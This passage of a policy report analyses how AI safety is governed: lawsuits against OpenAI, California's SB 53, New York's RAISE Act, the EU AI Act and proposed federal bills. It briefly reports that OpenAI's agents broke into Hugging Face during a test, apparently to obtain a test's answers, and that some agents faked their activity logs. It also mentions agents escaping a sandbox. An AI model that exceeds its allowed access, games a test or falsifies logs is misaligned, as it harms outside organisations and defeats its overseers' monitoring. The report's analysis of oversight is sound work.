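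Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on November 2 that Delaware had also served an investigative subpoena, a year after it approved OpenAI's restructuring. Delaware's attorney general supervises the Foundation as a charity, so her office can ask whether the directors used their powers over safety, as well as whether the company misled its customers. The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly investigating OpenAI and other developers by the end of September, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

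Most of the other state actions concern harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued in June 2026 under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, naming Sam Altman and the same two OpenAI organizations that California later named. Florida's Attorney General alleges that the defendants marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to Fischer in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*.

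That same month, 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI's treatment of its users. New York subpoenaed records on advertising, health data, children and older people (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI promised to respond constructively and said it already had protections for its customers (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

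These consumer cases use the same legal method as California's, but the link between promise and victim is much more direct. A parent who let a child use ChatGPT because OpenAI called it safe relied on that statement, while few people relied on what OpenAI said about its internal experiments. This lack of reliance is also an obstacle for private class actions, in which one lawsuit represents many people with similar complaints. California's Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice, and OpenAI says that the Hugging Face attack did not affect its customers' data or service.

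### The limits of suing afterward

All of these actions began after something had gone wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did limited damage, but an attack on a hospital or a power grid might cause irreversible harm, which a penalty would do little to remedy. The threat of a lawsuit can still make other companies more careful, but less so if they expect officials not to find out about incidents, and OpenAI's undisclosed incidents suggest that officials may not.

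Bonta sued about four months after the attack, which is quick by legal standards, but a judgment could take far longer. Santa Clara County's public nuisance case against lead paint makers began in 2000 and ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. AI companies will replace their models many times during a case that long, so a quick settlement with enforceable terms might protect the public better than a complete victory.

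The cases also depend on the priorities of a few officials, most of them elected. Attorneys general of both parties have taken an interest so far, so one election is less likely to end the scrutiny.

Using consumer law to enforce promises may also lead companies to promise less. If two companies run equally careless tests and only one has published a detailed monitoring policy, that company is easier to sue for deception. Its lawyers will want the next policy to describe what it "aims" to do. Disclosing problems can also create legal risk, since Bonta uses OpenAI's own reports about its agents' misbehavior against the company. Anthropic already describes many of its safety goals as less than hard commitments, although it began doing so before this suit.

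The risk is serious but can be overstated. Companies need to reassure business customers and investors, who may not accept silence. The nuisance claim and the ban on unfair practices can also apply to a company that promised nothing, and judges could treat a prompt, full disclosure more leniently than a partial one. A more dependable remedy is to require companies to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, as California and some other governments have begun to do.

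## Safety laws in California, New York and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union now legally require some of the safety practices that AI companies used to follow voluntarily. In the two states, a company still writes its own safety policy, but it must publish and follow that policy and report the most serious incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act goes further by also letting regulators judge whether a company's precautions are good enough and take a model off the market.

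### From voluntary policy to legal duty

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could create "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

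A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, without the audits or the shutdown requirement. Wiener's office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" so that every company competes under the same rules. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill before it passed.

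California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety policy, which the law calls a frontier AI framework (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The policy must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

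SB 53's requirement that companies "comply with" their own safety policies makes the biggest difference. Suppose a company writes that it will test every new model for help with biological weapons, then skips the test. Before 2026, an official would probably have had to show that the company had misled someone. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty for the skipped test itself. The company may still change its policy if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented a change like Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause.

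Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats much of California's SB 53 word for word but is stricter in a few places. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten subjects, whereas California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law. The large developers fund the office, which can write further rules.

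The European duties apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. Every provider must document its models and respect copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
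| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026; older models have until August 2, 2027 |
| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold | More than $500 million in the previous year for the main duties | Same as California | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | "Without undue delay" |
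| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on the most serious risks | No provisions | The EU's general whistleblower law, and a reporting tool at the AI Office |
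| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |

Illinois has since enacted a third state law, SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the law uses the same thresholds and New York's deadlines and penalties, but adds the outside audits that California dropped. From January 2028, large developers will need an independent audit of their compliance every year, with rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest. Illinois will therefore require by law the kind of external auditor that six companies promised in the White House accord.

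### The Code of Practice and the companies that signed it

The AI Act states its safety duties broadly, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign, but signatories can show that they comply by following the Code, while other companies have to show it in some other way.

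The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

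This arrangement puts more pressure on companies than the White House and Seoul pledges did. Meta could refuse to sign the Code, but the duties still apply to it. The companies that signed have a practical reason to follow the Code, because doing so is their simplest defense if the Commission investigates them.

### Why the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". His office later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant companies to report every security breach involving AI.

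The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

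The attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three. The fourth is less clear. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reads that exception as covering OpenAI's test. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, and some of the agents faked parts of their activity logs, so an official could have argued that the exception did not apply. The official would still have had to prove that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which would have been difficult because the attack's apparent aim was to find the answers to a test.

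A shorter deadline would not have helped, because OpenAI announced its agents' role in the attack two days after the alert that it says led it to stop the tests, which is within even New York's 72-hour limit. New York's law copied California's definition, so it presumably would not have covered the attack either. Mission Local says that SB 53 also did not cover the other incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed. Wiener believes that the bill Newsom vetoed would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since called for a stronger SB 53.

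Even when an incident qualifies, the public may learn little about it. Reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that does not name the companies.

### Employees who report a danger

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which AI company employees signed in 2024, objects that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal. SB 53 partly addresses this gap. It protects a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. It also protects employees who report violations of SB 53 itself.

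A company may not punish such an employee or use a contract to prevent the disclosure. An exit agreement like the ones OpenAI used until 2024 therefore could not lawfully stop safety staff from going to the attorney general. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

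SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices the same danger has to rely on older laws. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed the group of covered employees. These employees are protected only if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to supervise them or deal with the problem, and not if they go to a journalist or an outside researcher.

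OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in the autumn of 2026. They allege that the company punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers, which OpenAI denies. They would probably count as covered employees, but contact with outside researchers is not on the law's list.

### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older consumer protection and nuisance law.

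The European Union has moved faster. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, 2026).

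In September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after the companies' AI agents broke into other organizations. The office had found that the documents the companies shared voluntarily were insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The Commission is not known to have fined anyone or withdrawn a model.

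It may not have the power to act on these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree. Huxiu sets out the argument against coverage. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, so the duties may not begin until release. However, KQED reported that OpenAI had announced that the attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". If Sol was already on sale in Europe, the exclusion would not cover the whole incident.

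In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model. Its safety policy must address the risks of using models internally, but it only has to publish a report on each model when it releases that model.

### What the maximum penalty would mean for Anthropic

The maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, or about 0.003% of Anthropic's $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company took in $1 million about every 12 minutes during that period.

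A company deciding whether to break its own policy would compare the penalty with the potential gain. If skipping a test let Anthropic release a model a week early, and the earlier release raised that week's revenue by 1%, the company would gain about $8.5 million. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would keep about $7.5 million after paying the fine. The attorney general could allege more than one violation, but it would take 332 maximum penalties to reach 1% of the nine months' revenue.

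New York's $3 million penalty for later violations exceeds California's maximum by only about 24 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The EU's AI Act bases its maximum fine on worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, so a fine in 2027 would depend on Anthropic's revenue for all of 2026. At 3%, revenue from the first nine months alone would put the maximum at $996 million, nearly a thousand times California's.

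Besides leading to a penalty, a court's finding that a company had broken its published safety policy would worry business customers, and Anthropic's shareholders could cite it if they sued over misleading statements. Those consequences probably deter large companies more than the penalty does. SB 53 applies its civil penalties only to developers above the revenue threshold. A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must also report incidents, but the law provides no civil penalty if it fails to.

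### A model below the training threshold

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. Models among the most capable in the world can therefore fall outside the state laws' definition of a frontier model.

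Companies cannot get under the threshold by splitting training into stages, because SB 53 counts the compute from later training together with the original run. A model that used 7 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would count as a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Kaplan's statement implies that most of the year's Claude models did not reach the threshold.

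Anthropic is still covered if it has used more than 10^26 operations to train at least one model, or has begun training one that is meant to exceed that threshold. Kaplan's use of "most" suggests that it has. Its revenue makes it a large developer. Some of SB 53's duties would then apply to the whole company, but most apply only to the models above the threshold.

| Duty under SB 53 | Does it apply to a Claude model below 10^26 operations? |
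| --- | --- |
| Have a safety policy and follow it | The company must have one, but it need cover only the models above the threshold |
| Publish a report when releasing the model | No |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, though the law encourages it |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Probably not, because the law defines that risk by reference to frontier models |
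| Make no misleading statements about following the safety policy | Yes, if the company claims to have applied the policy to this model |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes |

SB 53's whistleblower rules also cover smaller models because they refer to "foundation models", a broader category with no training threshold. A safety researcher at Anthropic could therefore warn the attorney general about a dangerous smaller model and be legally protected, even though the company would have no duty to report an incident involving that model. The whistleblower rules would not apply to a company that had never trained or started training a model above the law's threshold.

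SB 53 requires a policy only for frontier models, but Anthropic may choose to cover its smaller models too. The law doesn't require that part of the policy, so it is unclear whether breaking it would violate SB 53.

The gap would be wider in New York, because the RAISE Act has the same threshold and no whistleblower rules. In the European Union, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be well above the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if its capabilities warrant it, which the American states cannot do.

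When California was debating SB 1047, critics warned that a fixed computing threshold could miss smaller models that became dangerous through more efficient training, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but the legislature would have to adopt them. A test based on capabilities would fit the danger better but be harder to apply, because a company can estimate how much computing it will use before training starts, but can't be sure how capable the model will be.

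### The federal attempt to override state laws

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Congress has not passed a law that preempts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That autumn, The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law* reported that Senator Ted Cruz was still promoting a national policy that could replace state rules.

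President Donald Trump then tried to limit the state laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An earlier draft had singled out SB 53 as a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law" and would have cut funding to states with similar laws, The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports. Wiener called the order "outrageous".

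An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The federal government would have to persuade a court that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. In August 2026, the accounting firm KPMG (2026) still described a challenge to the state AI laws as a possibility. By then Illinois had passed its own AI law, so the order did not stop other states from following California.

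The states have made it fairly easy for the federal government to take over if it writes its own rules. All three state laws allow officials to let companies report incidents under a federal standard instead, if it is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include audits as rigorous as its own. These provisions weaken the argument that state laws obstruct national rules, since companies would not have to follow both once adequate federal rules existed.

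### Objections to the laws

Business groups opposed SB 53 over cost and competitiveness. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among the bill's opponents, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. The cost objection is weak for companies with billions in revenue, most of which already published safety policies and test results. SB 53 lets them put the required information in the reports they already publish with new models. Audits will cost more, but only Illinois requires them. Wiener took the industry's resistance as a sign that the law was "actually doing something", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

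A more serious worry is that AI changes faster than legislatures can respond. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, warns that acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people unprotected. It proposes letting companies design their precautions and having the government check them, so that the evidence can guide later laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, also argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology outpaces detailed rules.

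SB 53's requirement that companies follow their published policies has worked well because the policies can change with the technology, but the numbers and definitions that lawmakers wrote into the law soon became outdated. Within a year, agents had hacked outside companies without triggering a report, and leading models had fallen below the training threshold. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

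In his order, Trump warned of "50 discordant State" standards. So far the differences between the state laws are small. A company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit, and an audit done for Illinois doesn't break any New York rule. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the three states' laws have nearly identical definitions and that OpenAI endorses them as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes a consensus forming around published safety policies. Trump's objection would be stronger if other states adopted rules that a company could not satisfy at the same time.

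Critics who want stricter rules object that companies still choose their own thresholds. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it decides that a model is too dangerous, but not to set the limit at any particular level. A company can comply with a lax policy, and adopting a stricter one increases its legal risk. This gives companies a reason to word their policies cautiously, much as consumer protection suits do.

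A published threshold lets outsiders compare companies and notice when one lowers its standards, but this information helps only if customers, investors or officials act on it. A California official who thinks a company's threshold is reckless can't order a stricter one. In Europe, the Commission can require a company to reduce a model's risks even if the company has followed its own policy, though it has not yet used that power.

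## Proposals for stronger governance

American laws now in force let AI companies set their own limits on risk, and only Illinois will require an outside audit. Stronger proposals would change how companies are structured, add outside experts to check them, give public officials more power, or make companies pay for the harm their models cause. None of the federal bills among these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

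### Changes inside the company

Lévesque examined whether legal structure affects what AI companies do. The study, which the AI Now Institute published in November 2026, compares the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. The three have nearly the same mission but different legal forms, and OpenAI's form has changed over time, which allows a further comparison.

The study found that structure alone did not hold the companies to their missions. In *Coming Soon*, a summary of the study, Lévesque (2026) writes that such structures "cannot withstand financial pressure" and expects stock market listings to weaken the mission further. The study compared only three companies, all of which need enormous amounts of capital, so it can show that no structure was enough, but not that structure made no difference. Lévesque's claim that the companies resolve "any tensions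 in favor of financial interest" is slightly overstated, since Anthropic kept its two limits on military use at the risk of losing billions of dollars.

Lévesque suggests that advocates take advantage of the companies' stock listings by buying shares, pressing the companies as stockholders, and using the additional disclosures that securities law requires. However, Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general votes, so activists can embarrass the company but cannot outvote its leaders. Securities law punishes misleading statements, so it would not penalize a company for openly putting profit first.

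#### Separate boards with their own staff

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce in court the present minimum of two directors who do not serve on both boards. They could negotiate a higher minimum, such as six of the eleven, and enforce it the same way. Google has no body to protect its mission, so it would have to create one before it could adopt a similar rule.

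*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review article, gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. It asks whether AI companies have been "solving for the wrong variable" by weakening shareholders, when other groups around the company may be a bigger threat to the mission. OpenAI's experience in 2023 supports this view. Its directors were already independent, but they lacked information and could not withstand pressure from the staff and Microsoft.

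Separate directors would therefore need their own experts and a budget that management could not cut. The OpenAI Foundation could afford this, since selling 0.1% of the shares it held at the end of 2025 would raise enough to pay 140 specialists $1 million each for a year. The specialists would read test results before a release and report only to the Foundation's directors. The money would still come from OpenAI shares, but the Foundation could sell enough in advance to cover several years.

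Stronger mission directors also need someone to hold them to account. *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk* warns that fully insulated guardians can harm investors and undermine their own mission. Jesse Fried makes a similar argument about Anthropic's trust.

#### Published documents

Outsiders have had to judge Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's safety committee without reading the documents that define their powers. Delaware could require every public benefit corporation (PBC) to publish its report on its public benefit and the agreements that determine who controls its board.

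Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, proposes a further "Public Risk Statement". The risk section takes up about 30% of Anthropic's prospectus, but it treats harms such as job losses and rogue agents as possible costs to the company. The statement would cover the harm to everyone else. It would have to explain, for example, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. A company could fill the statement with vague assurances, so it would be most useful if an outside auditor had to check it.

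#### A wider right to sue

Delaware's legislature could let parties other than large stockholders, such as the attorney general or a designated charity, sue to enforce a PBC's balancing duty. Before suing, they would have to give the board notice and time to correct the problem. The law could allow judges to order the board to act but not to award damages, which would remove the financial motive to sue.

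Deciding what the court should enforce is difficult. *AI Governance*, an article by the investment firm Variant, points out that one PBC promises to make industries "more productive" and another lists "bringing joy to our customers" among its public benefits. AI companies' missions are hardly more precise. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* notes that experts disagree about whether fast innovation or caution serves the public better. Even a plaintiff with standing would face the test in *Drakes Landing*, which protects almost any informed and disinterested decision.

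A right to sue would achieve more if it covered specific duties, such as publishing an audit or keeping a safety committee staffed. Limiting the right to designated plaintiffs would also prevent suits by competitors with motives like those OpenAI attributes to Elon Musk.

All these reforms leave much of the oversight to the company itself. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls AI companies' use of the PBC form "a wildly successful form of ethics-washing" because it helps them avoid closer oversight. Better boards could also help companies avoid it if lawmakers accepted them as a substitute for outside checks.

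### Outside checks

Gadinis argues for an independent evaluator because the people who run companies often hide failures. In scandals from the insurer Equity Funding in 1973 to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, he writes, insiders knew well before outsiders found out. At an AI company, even insiders may not know about a failure. Anthropic warns that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Gadinis credits Anthropic with working to develop an evaluator.

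Outside checks can take several forms. A compliance auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety policy. A verifier also judges whether the policy is good enough. An evaluator placed inside the company watches the work as it happens.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require both auditors and verifiers. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which went to committee on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. A developer of frontier models would need a compliance audit every year if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. With more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, it would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The process would work like this:

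1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the government and the company at the same time.
2. The company has 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems.
3. The verifier has another seven days to say whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of the report, the company sends the government its response and the verifier's opinion. It also publishes the report, with sensitive details removed.
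5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The report would go to the company and officials at the same time, so the company could not ask for a softer version before officials saw it. The verifier would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

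#### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company chooses its auditor and may pay for the audit. The payment cannot depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry.

These rules prevent crude bribes, but a company can still pressure a verifier without tying payment to the result, because it can hire someone more agreeable next time. Only a few companies are large enough to need a verifier, and a verifier with five clients that pay the same fee would lose a fifth of its income if one left. The auditors in the White House accord face the same pressure, and no licensing system limits it.

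The Commerce Department could instead assign the verifier and pay it from a fee on developers. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to pay a registration fee, so raising it would be a modest change. Companies would object that an assigned verifier might know little about their technology. The department could address this by letting each company reject one candidate without giving a reason.

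Under the bill, if a model fails to meet the safety standard, its verifier loses its license unless the verifier identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to carry out. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, because injured people would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to become a verifier, but it removes a strong financial reason to be careful.

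#### What the verifier would enforce

The standard is loose because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, which is an expected loss of $100 billion. It would meet the standard if its expected benefits were $200 billion, though few people would accept such a risk from a power plant.

The bill would penalize companies that refuse access or fail to respond, but not those that respond by rejecting a recommended fix. The Commerce Department could write rules on when a company must correct a problem. Without such rules, the government could use the verifier's findings to force a change only if the danger were imminent. The nuclear industry's inspectors had a similar problem at the Peach Bottom plant until the federal regulator stepped in.

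Even so, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement on Capitol Releases, while asking for improvements. That seems fair for the audit provisions, which would go well beyond California's law. The California law lets companies decide how to use outside evaluators.

#### Evaluators inside the company

METR's work at Anthropic in October 2026 shows how an evaluator inside a company might operate. But Anthropic invited METR and decided what to redact. A law could make such access permanent and give an official the final say over redactions. The FRONTIER Act has a similar procedure for redactions in verifiers' reports. If the attorney general thinks a company has removed too much, the Commerce Department must review the redaction within 30 days.

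Evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to see its problems as its managers do. Rotating them between companies would help, but each company would worry about its secrets leaking. The evaluators would also still lack an agreed standard to apply.

### More power for public officials

Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 would give an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department the legal authority to make companies fix problems that auditors can only report. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents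 within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent on September 29, 2026, a few hours before the White House released its accord with the companies. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting. He said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Two days later Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

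Access before release would let officials test a model while they could still influence the decision to sell it. It would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because one of the models involved was still in internal testing. The security controls might have helped. The ordinary deadline for reporting incidents is 30 days, twice as long as California's.

Although Cruz blocked Warner's bill, he was working with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar on his own bill about catastrophic risk. Two weeks before the block, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was meeting this duty. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026)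 reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

#### Emergency orders and licenses

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million per violation per day. That is about 8% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so it would be much harder to ignore than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

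Licensing puts the burden on a company to show that its model is acceptable before releasing it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing program in the Energy Department. According to PYMNTS, developers would have to submit information about their most advanced systems and could not deploy them until they met the program's criteria. The penalty for noncompliance would be at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Senator Ted Cruz chairs, in September 2025.

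A licensing requirement would prevent more harm than emergency orders if safety tests worked well, because officials would not have to prove that a disaster was close. But Anthropic says its tests can no longer clearly show when a model has crossed a danger threshold. Officials using the same tests would have to reject many safe models or approve some dangerous ones. Emergency orders are therefore better suited to current tests, provided officials learn about dangers in time.

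#### A ban and a global framework

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The ban addresses the possibility that no company or regulator could control a superintelligent system once it existed. Critics think the definition of a precursor would cover existing products, as the article's title suggests. A ban would have to be broad to work, because nobody can say exactly at what point AI systems would stop being safe.

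Stanciuc (2026) reported in September that Congress had no timetable for voting on the ban, Hawley's safety bill or Kennedy's proposal for a way to shut down AI systems (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

American law also cannot stop a company in another country. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Governments would have to negotiate common rules, decide what inspectors could see, and enforce the rules on companies in their own territory. The Secretary-General cannot compel them to do so. The United States and China stayed out of the weaker Paris Call two weeks earlier, so a binding agreement within a year seems unlikely.

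### Liability and insurance

Unlike a fine for breaking a rule, liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. Under ordinary negligence law, victims usually have to prove carelessness, which is difficult when the evidence is in the company's own systems and courts have few accepted standards for safe AI. Strict liability would require victims to prove only that the company's model caused the harm.

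In a hypothetical case, a company's model has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, and a safeguard costing $50 million a year would cut that chance to 1%.

| Rule | Expected cost of liability without the safeguard | Expected cost with it | Does the $50 million safeguard save the company money? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence, with a 20% chance that victims can prove carelessness | $40 million | $0 | No |
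| Strict liability | $200 million | $100 million | Yes |
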